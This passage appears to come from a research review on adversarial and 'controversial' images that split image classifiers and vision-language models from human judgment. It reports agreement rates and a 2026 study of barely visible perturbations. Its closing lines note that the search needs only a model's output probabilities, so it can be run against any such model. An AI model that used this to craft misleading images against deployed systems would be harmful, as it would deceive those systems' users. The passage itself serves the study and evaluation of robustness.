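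None of these measures replaces a search for images that mislead the generative classifier itself. The four robust classifiers agreed with people on 65% to 72% of the images made with other networks, but on only about half of the images made to target them. A generative classifier's agreement with people could drop in the same way. Reznik and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative classifiers place the boundaries between ImageNet categories closer to where people place them.

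Training with language makes encoders rely more on shape, but the search for nearly blank images that mislead an encoder found them for encoders trained with language as well as for those trained without it.

Current vision-language models are still targets of attacks that are hard to see. In the 2026 study that used images made to mislead such models, people missed most of the changes when these were limited to 8 brightness steps. That result measures how visible the changes were, not how often a typical model fails. It also doesn't cover larger changes, where a model's categories may differ from people's even if the model resists small ones. The search for controversial images needs only a classifier's probabilities, not its weights, so researchers could run it on any vision-language model that outputs a probability for each of two labels.
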